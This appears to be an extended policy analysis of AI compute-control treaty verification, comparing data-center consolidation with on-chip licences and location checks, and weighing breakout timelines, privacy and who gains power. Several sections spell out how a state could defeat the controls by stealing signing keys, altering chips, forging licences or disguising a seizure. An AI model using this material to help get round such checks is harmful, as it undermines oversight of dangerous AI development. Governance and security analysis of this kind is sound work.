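The dispute procedure in the Scher draft is too slow to stop a breakout. A government accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. In five days the site could do about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the total used to train GPT-4. A member can also ask for a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice to a suspected site. But the whole council has to agree, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own sites.

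However, the draft would let any member with credible evidence of a forbidden project act without waiting for the council. The member could take what the draft calls protective actions, which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes. It should try sanctions and other pressure first unless there is no time. It would have to state publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and the council would review the action afterwards.

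Scher and colleagues give precedents from Iran for attacking a facility. Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear facilities, and the United States followed nine days later. In nine days, a site with 100,000 chips could do about 8 × 10^25 FLOP. A strike after nine days would therefore be in time to stop a 10^26 FLOP run, but not a GPT-4-sized one.

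Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but the United States and China both do. Under the draft, members promise not to treat a measured strike as a provocation, but a government that had just expelled its inspectors is unlikely to keep that promise. Military action is therefore a more believable threat against a smaller country. If the United States or China abandoned the limit, the more believable threat is that the other would do the same and start training. That could deter a government that expects to lose the race, but carrying it out would end the treaty.

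Consolidation makes sabotage easier because attackers know where to aim. In the example country, one address holds 100,000 of the 125,000 chips. If the owner spread those chips in groups of 16, an attacker would have to find 6,250 addresses. But the host government could also seize one building more easily than 6,250. Most of this advantage to the government exists without a treaty, because companies have built very large data centers for their own reasons. In the example, consolidation moved only 2% of the chips, so it added very little to what the government could seize at the largest site.

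Scher and colleagues considered requiring data centers to be far from cities but left the rule out. One reason is that they think a saboteur could probably shut down a data center without much harm to people nearby, perhaps just by cutting its power supply.

They suggest other ways to lengthen breakout or discourage it:

- **Production caps.** The council could limit how many AI chips factories make each year, so that no country builds up a stock large enough for a quick breakout.
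- **Hosting abroad.** Governments could put important data centers in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy the chips if the owner's government left the treaty.
- **Kill switches.** The United States and China could each install a device in the other's clusters that shuts the chips off permanently.

A host that has seized the building can cut the cable to a kill switch, just as an owner can block a shutdown order to a chip. To work despite this, the switch would have to trigger when its signal stopped, but then an ordinary network failure could destroy billions of dollars' worth of hardware.

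The draft also requires a country to give a year's notice before withdrawing and, during that year, to send its larger clusters abroad or make them permanently unusable. This would help with a government that wants to leave peacefully, but one planning a breakout has no reason to give notice. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the chips may make breakout too quick, but they chose to keep them so that people could go on using existing AI. If governments instead destroyed the chips and dismantled the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

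### One chip's key and the signing key

The consequences of stealing a key depend heavily on which key it is. Someone who extracts a single chip's key can impersonate only that chip, so freeing 1,000 chips this way takes 1,000 extractions.

Having to repeat the work on every chip is a serious obstacle for a smuggler but may be a small one for a state. Suppose that altering a chip takes one technician an hour and $1,000 in parts. Altering all the chips at the large site would cost $100 million in parts, about 3% of what the chips are worth. Five hundred technicians working eight-hour shifts would finish in 25 days, with the first 10,000 chips ready in two and a half. Ansari's argument that a state couldn't afford to alter thousands of chips holds if each chip takes far longer. At a week of laboratory time per chip, altering all the chips at the site would take 2,000 laboratory-years.

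Anyone who copied the signing key could sign licences, or firmware without any licence check, for a whole generation of chips without opening one of them. An employee could leak the key, hackers could steal it, or a government could order the holder to hand it over. Under the proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, several governments would have to sign, so a thief would need to steal several keys.

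A flaw in firmware that many chips share can do similar damage, since anyone who learns of it can exploit it on every chip that has it.

### The published record

Researchers have repeatedly defeated hardware protections on commercial chips since 2025. In early October 2025, SecurityWeek reported that researchers had used a $50 device to defeat the confidential computing features in Intel and AMD processors. Later that month, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University defeated newer versions of these features with equipment costing under $1,000. They also broke the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, which relies on the processor in the same server, according to SecurityWeek. Both attacks required physical access to the machine.

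A third attack, by a team from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, followed in September 2026. The attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access, and the equipment costs under $200, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The team showed that, on Intel's system, a machine under the attacker's control could pass the check meant to prove that it had started with trusted software. A treaty that relied on attestation would depend on that check.

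After the second attack, AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix because its product isn't meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel (2025) took the same position. CNAS had warned in 2024 that companies don't usually design these features to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware.

The makers' position is reasonable for ordinary customers, who can usually trust a cloud company such as Microsoft or Google. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that designers have accepted weaker protection against physical attacks in exchange for speed, and that customers must rely on the cloud company to guard the servers. Under a treaty, though, the party guarding the servers may be the one suspected of cheating, so either the hardware has to withstand physical attacks by its host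 or inspectors have to guard it.

These attacks defeated features that protect data and prove what software is running. They don't show how much it would cost to break a sealed enclosure with tamper sensors, which nobody sells for AI chips.

Two other cases are closer to breaking an operating licence, because they removed limits that the maker had imposed. In November 2026 an engineer known as Kate unlocked 80 gigabytes of memory for $8 on a discontinued Nvidia cryptocurrency-mining card sold with 8 gigabytes (Leong, 2026, *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU*). Ernicke's *Nvidia-Mining-GPU* reports that the change worked on nine of the ten cards she examined and that she also activated extra processing units. The change must be made separately on each card, so it resembles the theft of one chip's key.

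The other case resembles the loss of a signing key. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked*, one firmware exploit removed a half-speed limit on AI work from three generations of Nvidia's gaming cards and doubled the RTX 4090's peak speed on such work. Nvidia presumably set both limits to separate its cheaper products from its expensive ones, not to withstand a hostile state. A treaty control would have stronger protection, but it would also attract better-funded attackers.

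### How soon anyone would notice

Other governments would learn of a seizure almost immediately, because the inspectors would be expelled and the cameras would go dark. A government might try to disguise the seizure by reporting a fire or a power failure and asking the inspectors to leave for their safety. At 10^20 operations per second, the site needs less than three hours to break the strictest limit, so the treaty would have to set in advance how long a site may stay out of contact before others treat it as seized. A short period would produce false alarms when there are real fires or power failures.

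Stealing a key does not alert anyone, because the chips' reports continue to arrive and look correct. If a government altered 10,000 chips at a declared site to report ordinary work while training a forbidden model, they could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about four months. A seized site with ten times as many chips would take 12 days, but other governments would know about the seizure.

Some key thefts would leave traces. If two computers answered with the same chip's key from different places, the verifier would know one was an imitation. A chip using a licence that the authority had no record of issuing would suggest a stolen signing key. But a thief with that key could also install firmware that hid the forged licence, and then only evidence from outside the chip could expose it. A power meter that both sides trusted might show that supposedly idle chips were busy, though it would have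 more trouble telling training from ordinary heavy use.

Inspectors on site would also make the theft harder. Altering 10,000 chips at the rate assumed above takes 10,000 hours of work, which would be difficult to do unnoticed under cameras and seals. At an uninspected site, the cheat could spread the work over years.

### Repairing the damage

After a seizure ends, inspectors can return, count the chips and replace the seals. The count would have to be thorough, because 32 missing H100s could complete a 10^24 FLOP run within a year. If 32 of 100,000 chips were missing, inspectors would have to check about 9,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. They would also need to check whether the host had altered the chips it left behind.

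They couldn't recover the model, because even one the size of Llama 3.1 405B fits on a single hard drive and the government could have made many copies. The same is true of a model trained with stolen keys. Under either method, recovering from a violation therefore means preventing the next one.

If a thief extracts one chip's key, the verifier can cancel it and treat the chip as unmonitored. Theft of the signing key is harder to repair. The authority can create a new one, but the chips must then receive firmware that rejects the old one, and a cheat would keep the old firmware and go on using forged licences. The security module that CNAS proposes could force a cheat to install an update that fixes an ordinary flaw, but a thief who could sign firmware could make a false update that the module would accept. If the maker has permanently built the key's public half into the chips, no update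 can replace it.

Hardware flaws may be fixable only by designing new chips. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to make AI chips secure enough in the first place. Correcting a basic flaw might take about as long, and the old chips would then stay in use for several more years.

Governments could meanwhile move the affected chips into declared facilities as a backup for the failed on-chip controls. They could do this only if they knew where the chips were, which is a reason to keep the register up to date even after on-chip controls seem reliable.

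### Licence length as a limit on breakout

On-chip controls could also serve as the backup for consolidation, an option Scher and colleagues mention. If the chips need operating licences and other governments must approve each renewal, those governments can withhold approval after a seizure, and the chips will stop when their current licences expire. A strike or a kill switch would require the governments to do more than withhold approval.

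The length of the licence then determines the most the site can compute. The table assumes that the government seizes the site just after a renewal.

| Licence length | Computing before expiry | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 13 times GPT-4's training |
| 7 days | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | 3 times GPT-4's training |
| 1 day | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | Twice the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 |
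| 1 hour | 4 × 10^23 FLOP | Below the strictest ban |

A 30-day licence is therefore nearly useless against a well-prepared government that wants to train a 10^26 FLOP model. A one-day licence would prevent that run and also enforce a limit of 10^25 FLOP. Only licences shorter than three hours would enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP at this site.

Staggering the licences would reduce the risk without shortening them. If the 30-day licences expired evenly through the month, the average chip would have 15 days left whenever the government seized the facility, which halves the total to 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Chips would also start losing their licences on the first day, which would disrupt the run.

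Short licences make a site more vulnerable to faults in the licensing system. With one-hour licences, any fault lasting longer than an hour would stop every service the data center provides. A large site, which has its own engineers and could keep a backup connection, can manage this risk more easily than a hospital can. Smaller sites can also renew less often. Ten thousand chips with a one-day licence, or a thousand with an 11-day licence, would perform just under 10^24 FLOP before the licence expired, unless the government collected chips from several sites.

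Expired licences would limit the use of the model as well as its training. A government that finished a run on day 12 would still need thousands of chips to use the model on a large scale. If its chips stopped working on day 30, it would have the model but could run it only on unlicensed or undeclared chips.

All this assumes that the government can't remove the licence check, even though after a seizure it holds every chip and there are no inspectors. Hardware that only reveals tampering may be enough during ordinary inspections, but after a breakout the government is already cheating openly, so only hardware that resists tampering helps.

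The licence is still useful if it delays the government long enough for others to act. On the assumptions above, if altering each chip took one hour of work, the site would have 10,000 altered chips after two and a half days, and they would need another 28 hours to reach 10^24 FLOP. If each chip took a week in a laboratory, the licences would delay the breakout by years.

A careful government would try to defeat both methods together. It could steal the signing key while the inspectors were still in the building, leave the chips unaltered so there was nothing to find, and forge its own licences once the inspectors had gone. Negotiators should therefore treat the signing key as a breakout risk and shouldn't assume an expired licence would stop the chips if only one organisation held that key.

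### Tests that would put numbers on it

The most important unknown is how long it takes to alter a protected chip. Governments could find out through open tests that give independent teams protected chips and offer a prize for defeating them. CNAS recommends a public prize, rewards for reporting flaws and government teams that attack the designs, beginning with the security features on today's chips. The organisers should publish the cost and time for the hundredth chip as well as the first, since a state would have to repeat the work thousands of times, and they could do so without revealing the method. If the hundredth chip took an hour, licences would add only days to the time a breakout takes. If it took a week, they would be among the best protections available.

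A chip company could also rehearse losing its signing key by replacing the key on a few thousand chips in its own data centers and recording how many accept the new one. An operator could time its engineers as they reconnect a data center that inspectors have divided into pods. Rewiring time may be the cheapest source of delay, and measuring it requires no new technology.

Treaty members could publish response plans before the treaty begins. The plans would state how many hours of lost contact count as a seizure, who decides to withhold licences, and which sanctions would follow. Members could then hold an unannounced drill at a real site and measure the time from the loss of the first camera feed to the decision to withhold licences. If that took five days, a one-day licence would have expired on its own, while a 30-day licence would have most of its time left.

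## What each method reveals about owners and users

Cameras, seals, short licences and location checks all make cheating harder by giving outsiders more information about the chips. Ansari describes a conflict between a verifier's need for enough evidence and the need of companies and governments to keep their secrets. The methods differ in whom the verifier observes, what it records, how often it records it and who receives the record.

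| Method | Whom the verifier observes | What it records | How often | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors at a declared facility | The operator, and sometimes its customers | Chip counts, video, power use, logs of work, samples of code and data | Continuously at large sites | The treaty body and other governments |
| The search for clusters | Chip buyers, sellers and technicians | Purchases, interviews, electricity use | Mostly at the start, then on suspicion | Domestic authorities, who share some of it |
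| Location check | Every owner of a covered chip | Rough position | Perhaps daily | The chip maker or a regulator |
| Operating licence | Every owner of a covered chip | The chip's identity, and sometimes how much it has worked | At each renewal | The licensing authority |
| Workload attestation | Every developer using covered chips | Fingerprints of code and data, or only a verdict | At each job | The verifier |

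### A few sites, watched closely

In the example country with 125,000 chips, inspectors would cover 98% of the chips at 22 sites. The site operators would bear most of the burden, and developers who use their chips would bear some. Under Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues, anyone planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP has to show the technical body all the training code and data beforehand. The body can also ask for copies of the model during and after training.

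Sixteen H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so the rule would cover some university projects and might require a medical lab to show patients' records to foreign officials. The draft requires a log of who looked at the data and forbids inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of the building. Chatbot users could also lose some privacy, because the verifier needs the questions they typed to rerun a sample of the chatbot's work. The neutral data center described earlier would limit this loss, because it releases only the result of the check.

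Under Article X, the technical body would pass everything it receives or produces to the United States and China without filtering it. The same article requires the body's staff to protect commercial and state secrets, but the two governments would still receive a Brazilian cloud company's files, for example. Article VII gives some governments' own secrets more protection by allowing lighter inspection of sites that are sensitive for national security, with more automatic equipment and less access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues admit that other members may find this unfair.

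Owners of small clusters would have to give up physical possession of their machines, and both the inspectors and the company that runs the receiving site would have access to them.

### How governments would find the clusters

The search for clusters would affect people who don't own one. Scher and colleagues expect governments to order everyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents to report them. Authorities would check the reports against several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors, including universities' purchases. Investigators would interview researchers, hardware sellers and the technicians who install cooling equipment, and enter suspicious buildings. Police could pose as buyers or sellers of unregistered chips.

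These powers would affect large owners least, because their sites are visible from outside. For domestic searches, Scher and colleagues rate satellite images as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 chips or more, and sales records as very useful for clusters of 1,000 or more. They rate sting operations as useful only for clusters of around 100 chips or fewer.

A sales record doesn't show which buyers are hiding something, so authorities would have to investigate many with nothing to declare. Governments would also make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, in case someone built a cluster from chips bought individually. The treaty notes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* do not call for registering every such chip, because few should remain outside the clusters once governments have catalogued them.

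On-chip controls would make much of this search unnecessary for new chips, but governments would still need the same powers to find chips already sold. The draft also provides for interviewing AI researchers and monitoring where they work, to enforce its limits on research. A treaty could include such limits whichever way it controlled the chips.

### What the chips would disclose

If all 125,000 chips in the example country had on-chip controls and reported daily, the verifier would receive about 46 million signed messages a year. What they revealed would depend on the control. From least to most revealing, a chip could disclose:

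1. Its country, as with Nvidia's optional monitoring tool.
2. Its approximate position. A timed reply places a chip within about 80 kilometers, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*.
3. The state of its firmware, as a hash.
4. The other chips it works with, which a verifier needs to know to limit the size of a group.
5. The amount of computing it has done.
6. What it ran, as signed fingerprints of the code and data.

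Even the items near the top reveal a lot when collected together. The positions of ten thousand chips can be used to map a country's data centers, and a writer for Tech Policy Press warned that tracking could broadcast sensitive locations. Reporting a chip's location only to within 80 kilometers hides the building, but still shows when 5,000 chips arrive in a remote region. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* recommends rules on who may see such information and act on it, because careless designs could help governments increase surveillance.

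How much a licence reveals depends on how it expires. An owner renews a licence for a fixed number of clock cycles only after the chip has used them, so the timing of renewals shows how busy the chip is. If a chip takes 12 days to use cycles that would last six days of continuous work, it is idle half the time. A licence with an expiry date runs out whether or not the chip works, so a renewal shows only that the owner still wants to use the chip. Combining the two kinds of expiry suits a compute limit best, but renewals would again show how busy the chip is.

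A hash also gives only partial protection. Nobody can turn it back into the original code, but anyone who already has the code can recognise its hash. For example, a verifier could calculate the hash of an openly released model and learn which chips had loaded that model.

Many owners already share similar data with Nvidia. Its Fleet Intelligence service, now free to data center customers, collects each chip's use, memory traffic, power draw and temperature, according to Converge Digest. The Fund argues that reporting a rough location is much less invasive, and it does involve much less data. But Nvidia's tool is optional, and customers can read its code. A mandatory control could also have published code, but owners couldn't refuse it.

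### Answers limited to yes or no

Under the most private design, the verifier would learn only whether the developer had kept the rule. In the version Petrie and colleagues describe, the device writes a signed receipt for each piece of work. A program on the device then combines the receipts into a single signed statement, for example that a model's training stayed below 10^24 FLOP. The owner keeps the receipts.

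This works only if a program can answer the question without human help. If the question takes judgement, such as whether an unfamiliar training method is forbidden, a person has to read the receipts. Petrie and colleagues suggest doing this in a controlled room, where the owner watches what the verifier's representative looks at and the representative can take away only what they remember.

The verifier has to trust that the chip runs only approved software, that nobody has copied its key, and that the total includes every chip. The designs in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* depend on secure boot, a start-up check that blocks unapproved system software. They also require that nobody can disable this check without leaving traces. After the recent attacks on confidential computing, a verifier has little reason to trust a report of compliance from today's chips unless inspectors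 guard the chips.

The owner has to trust that the message contains only the answer. Both sides could read the program's code beforehand and check that the chips run that version. A Chinese owner would still have to trust hardware that an American company designed.

The treaty would also have to specify the question and how often the verifier may ask it. A verifier who could choose a new cap each time could ask whether the total was below half the limit, then, depending on the answer, whether it was below a quarter or three-quarters, and so on. Twenty answers would reveal the total to within about a millionth of the limit.

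### The Clipper Chip

Opponents of on-chip controls often cite the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the National Security Agency developed in 1993. A year later, a researcher at AT&T revealed a major flaw in the design. Only one commercial phone ever used the chip, and political support for it collapsed, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*.

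Nvidia brought up the episode in August 2025, after China's regulator had questioned it about alleged remote controls in its H20 chips, as CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips* reports. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company argued that built-in controls give attackers a single point to exploit, but it did not object to optional software that the user controls. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy thinks attackers could also use operating licences and fixed sets to shut down the systems that depend on the chips.

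The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location checks differ from the Clipper chip in three ways. A software update can add them, whereas Clipper needed new hardware. They can't read data or monitor work, whereas Clipper gave access to private messages. Companies would run them openly and hold the resulting data themselves, whereas Clipper was a classified government program.

For location checks, the second difference answers most of the privacy objection. The third is weaker than the Fund suggests. Senator Cotton's original bill, the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end-user. Representative Huizenga's version, the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has the same clause but exempts chips inside the United States. Either bill would therefore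 let the department hold this data even when nobody suspected a diversion.

The reply works poorly for workload attestation, whose purpose is to monitor work. It would partly hold for a design that gives only a yes-or-no answer and keeps code and data private. But owners would then depend on the design having no serious flaw, and the AT&T researcher found one in Clipper.

A licence check reads no content, so the comparison with wiretapping fails. The Fund also promises that a location check can't disable a chip, but licences are designed to do that. The Fund says that the Act explicitly forbids kill switches. Huizenga's version provides only that nothing in it directs the Commerce Secretary to require one, which is not a ban.

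### A stricter limit needs more information

The choice of limit affects privacy at least as much as the choice of method. Inspectors can enforce a cap on cluster size by counting the chips in a building and checking how they are connected, without reading the operator's code. An on-chip control for the same cap would report which chips may exchange data, but not the data itself.

To enforce a cap on training FLOP, a verifier has to tell training from other work, recognise jobs that belong to the same model, and add them up over months. Inspectors would need logs and reruns of the work to do this, while on-chip controls would need attestation. Power readings would reveal less than either method, and researchers don't yet know how well such readings can limit a dishonest operator. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper bound on the computing an operator could hide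 within a given power record.

How much an operator must reveal also depends on the level of the limit. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the operator of a site with 10,000 H100s has to account for almost every chip-hour. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes 280 million chip-hours, more than three years of the site's capacity. Under that limit, the verifier could leave the site's work private for years, provided it knew that the operator wasn't combining these chips with others elsewhere.

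### A cloud company, a university and a private owner

| Owner | Under consolidation | Under on-chip controls | Which intrudes less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company with 100,000 chips | Keeps its chips but admits permanent inspectors, who may see customers' data | Sends signed reports and admits inspectors less often | On-chip controls, once attestation is reliable |
| University with 64 chips | Moves its chips to another building and uses them remotely | Keeps its chips, which report on themselves | On-chip controls |
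| Private owner of four chips | Declares nothing, though the purchase may appear in sales records | Owns chips that report for as long as they work | Consolidation |

Under a cap on training FLOP, the cloud company's advantage from on-chip controls is still hypothetical, because location checks and licences reveal much less than inspectors would but do not show whether a training run broke the cap. The university has an advantage from on-chip controls only if its chips total more than 16 H100-equivalents. At or below that threshold, consolidation would not affect them, and on-chip controls would be the more intrusive method.

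There is little reason to make a private owner's chips report constantly. Four H100s cost about $124,000 and would take eight years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Designers could spare such owners by making chips report, or ask for permission, only when they join a group larger than 16. Petrie and colleagues' permanent set of permitted uses would allow something similar. But a cheat could use the same exemption to train one model across many small groups of chips, none of which would report.

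## Who gains power under each method

Information about other people's chips gives more power to those who can act on it. A verification method could let its operators see what others are computing, stop it, seize the chips for their own use, or favour some users over others. Governments and chip companies can already do some of this without a treaty, so each method should be judged by how much power it would add.

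### What governments and companies can already do

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from two new models made by Anthropic, an American AI developer, as Fortune (2026) reported. The order covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. It gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). To be sure of complying, the company switched the models off for all customers, including Americans. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day, according to a company message quoted by Willison (2026).

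The government's order to Anthropic didn't require anyone to enter a data center or alter a chip. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies a 2018 export control law as the likely legal basis. Under that law, the Commerce Department can send a company a private letter saying that it needs a licence for a given activity. The department has often used such letters to restrict chip sales to named Chinese buyers, but never on this scale. The government didn't publish the order or explain why only Anthropic received one. Some observers suspected that officials were targeting the company, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February.

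Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners whose identities the government knew. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a president could use this power to help friends. It gives a hypothetical example in which one party's national committee gets a new model before an election while the other party's has to wait. The Center, a critic of the administration, grants that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But outsiders can't check, because the government has kept its framework for new models secret. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the details nobody had made public.

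Chip companies have similar power over their customers. In November 2026, Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud companies that at least 51% of their revenue must come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). At the end of that month, it began requiring cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to prove where their chips are using its Fleet Intelligence monitoring tool, which had been optional (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). Nvidia will also reportedly send inspectors to check in person (Udinmwen, 2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (IANS, 2026) links the timing to questions that Nvidia was about to face in Congress.

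These measures work because the companies have to obey American law or want to keep buying American products. They do little against a foreign owner who already has the chips and wants nothing more from the United States. Consolidation and on-chip controls would both work against that owner, but they would give power to different people.

### Consolidation: the host, the operator and the council

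The host government gains the most obvious power, since its police can enter any declared facility. This changes little at the largest sites, because the government already knows where they are, but the register of smaller clusters gives it new information. A government that wanted to silence a university or a news organisation would no longer have to search for its chips. It could look them up in the register and order one facility to disconnect them.

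The company that runs the facility gains power over the small owners who had to move their chips into its building. It could overcharge them, repair their machines last, or favour its own products if it competes with them. Cloud customers face the same risk now, but they can change providers. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an owner would need approval from the treaty's technical body to move chips to another facility. That body could also tell a government to merge its sites, which would leave owners with fewer operators to choose from.

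The council that directs the inspectors has the widest powers, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. It appoints and can dismiss the head of the technical body, and its members fund the budget. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, anywhere in the world, and either can refuse or demand changes. A quarrel between the United States and China could therefore stop a Brazilian hospital from training a model on its own scans.

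The technical body could also exempt work that its head considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, even above the 10^24 limit. Exemptions are sensible because they keep useful work going, but they also let officials choose between companies. A carmaker with an exemption could train models that its competitors were forbidden to train. Either council member could veto an exemption that favoured the other side, but the veto would not prevent favours that suited both.

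In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the limits alone, and the change would stand for 30 days unless the council stepped in. If the head lowered the cluster threshold from 16 H100-equivalents to eight, a laboratory with 16 chips would suddenly have an undeclared cluster.

Other countries would have much less influence. The council could invite selected governments to join its debates and might admit new members later. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would have no seat. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the treaty and accept inspections, as it does for nuclear material. The 15-country council in Yudkowsky and Soares's draft spreads power more widely, but a majority could overrule the United States or China, so either would be less likely to sign.

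### Is the present course more dangerous?

Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse parts of their agreement, such as the gathering of AI infrastructure, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. They argue that the world is already heading for something worse. They expect a private company, perhaps with government help, to build the first superintelligence with very little public oversight. Perhaps one to ten people would control it and might gain economic, military or technological power that nobody could challenge. A halt would allow time to build institutions that could prevent this.

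They also point out that many of the powers in their treaty already exist. The American government conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. Where the treaty would extend such powers, they suggest limiting them to narrow purposes, making their use transparent and requiring several countries to agree.

The argument depends on a superintelligence that obeys its owners, because one that obeyed nobody would not give those ten people any power. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to build one that obeys, so by their account extinction is the more likely danger. Anyone who agrees has a much stronger reason to support a halt than the fear of tyranny. Readers who doubt that superintelligence is coming soon have little reason to accept either argument, and would mainly see the new inspection powers.

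In June 2026 the American government showed that it could withdraw a company's best models within hours, which also complicates the forecast of "minimal public oversight". This makes a takeover by a few executives somewhat less likely, but the officials who gave the order were few too, and they acted in secret. They might be part of the small group that controls a superintelligence.

During a halt, governments could still use existing models for censorship and surveillance, and a government with a register of its country's chips could more easily decide who else may run those models. The treaty might therefore reduce the chance of an extreme concentration of power while making ordinary repression slightly easier.

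None of this favours consolidation over on-chip controls. Scher and colleagues compare an agreement with no agreement, and an agreement that relied on on-chip controls would prevent the same superintelligence if the controls worked. Choosing between the two methods requires comparing the powers that each would create.

### On-chip controls: whoever signs

Chips of the same type all check firmware against the same public key, so a maker that signs a new version once can use it on a million chips. Owners of today's chips can decline to install it, but the security module CNAS proposes would remove that choice.

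Refusing a licence takes even less effort. In the example country with 125,000 chips, a foreign government that wanted to seize them would have to enter 22 declared sites and at least 157 offices, hospitals and laboratories. If the chips all needed 30-day licences that expired evenly through the month, the licensing authority could stop about 4,000 of them a day by not renewing their licences. This would require no troops, and the authority could resume the licences just as easily. A government might therefore be willing to delay a renewal even if it would never bomb a data center.

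CNAS suggests that either the manufacturer or a regulator could issue the licences. At first, either choice would put the power in the United States, because American companies design most of the chips and must obey American export law. The Commerce Department could plausibly send a chip maker a private letter, like those it already uses, telling it to stop renewing one customer's licences. The customer would notice, but the public might never learn why.

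CNAS sees an advantage in how few countries supply advanced chips, since only they would have to agree to build in the controls. Its list of partners for the United States includes Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Under such controls, foreigners would decide whether the chips in most other countries' hospitals and banks kept working.

The controls are partly meant to give whoever runs them the power to treat buyers differently. CNAS wants them to replace broad export bans with restrictions on particular users, so that harmless buyers in a suspect country could still get chips. Country-wide rules can be crude. According to *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026), the American rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and designates all five as an "unacceptable risk of diversion".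 A Brazilian university would be better off with chips that need a licence to run than with no chips. But it would depend on the licensing authority for as long as it used them, whereas an export licence matters only until the chips arrive.

| Power | What exists in 2026 | What consolidation adds | What on-chip controls add |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | Nvidia makes some foreign cloud companies prove where their chips are | A register of clusters for the host, and access to sites for foreign inspectors | Reports to the maker or regulator from every covered chip |
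| Stop | The Commerce Department can make an American company withdraw a model | Inspectors can refuse a training run or insist on cutting the power | The licensing authority can let a chip's licence expire in any country |
| Seize | A government can take property on its own territory | Addresses for the smaller clusters, and fewer buildings to enter | Almost nothing, since a stopped chip is useless to everyone |
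| Favour | Nvidia and the US government choose who gets chips and early access to models | The technical body can exempt some work from the limits | The authority can renew some owners' licences and delay others |

The last two rows matter most for ordinary users. A host government that seizes a site can use the chips itself, while a licensing authority can only stop others from using them. But the authority can quietly discriminate among owners anywhere in the world, one chip at a time.

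### China's questions and Nvidia's answer

China objected to such power before anyone had built it. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. According to TRT World, the regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. It also asserted, citing American AI experts, that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The regulator demanded an explanation and supporting documents (Fortune, 2025).

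Nvidia replied the same day that its chips contained no back doors and gave nobody a way to control them remotely. The regulator had relied on China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information to summon Nvidia and demand answers. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that Chinese law doesn't normally treat a summons as a penalty. The regulator's claim about remote shutdown is not evidence that the H20 had such a function.

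In August 2025 NVIDIA argued that its chips should never have kill switches. It compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It also listed systems that use its chips, including medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, to show what a hacker could disable.

The list is less persuasive than it looks, because CNAS would put licences mainly on data center chips and exempt most consumer hardware. An operating licence that buyers know about also differs from a secret back door. But the parking brake is a good comparison for the buyer's dependence on the seller. A driver who knew the dealer could control the brake remotely would still have reason to buy another car, especially if the dealer had to obey a hostile government.

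According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Nvidia saw tracking and back doors as one problem, since either could make foreign customers stop trusting it. A location check can't switch a chip off, but the licences in Representative Foster's planned bill could. If that bill passes, China's fear of remote shutdown would be reasonable for any chip the bill covers.

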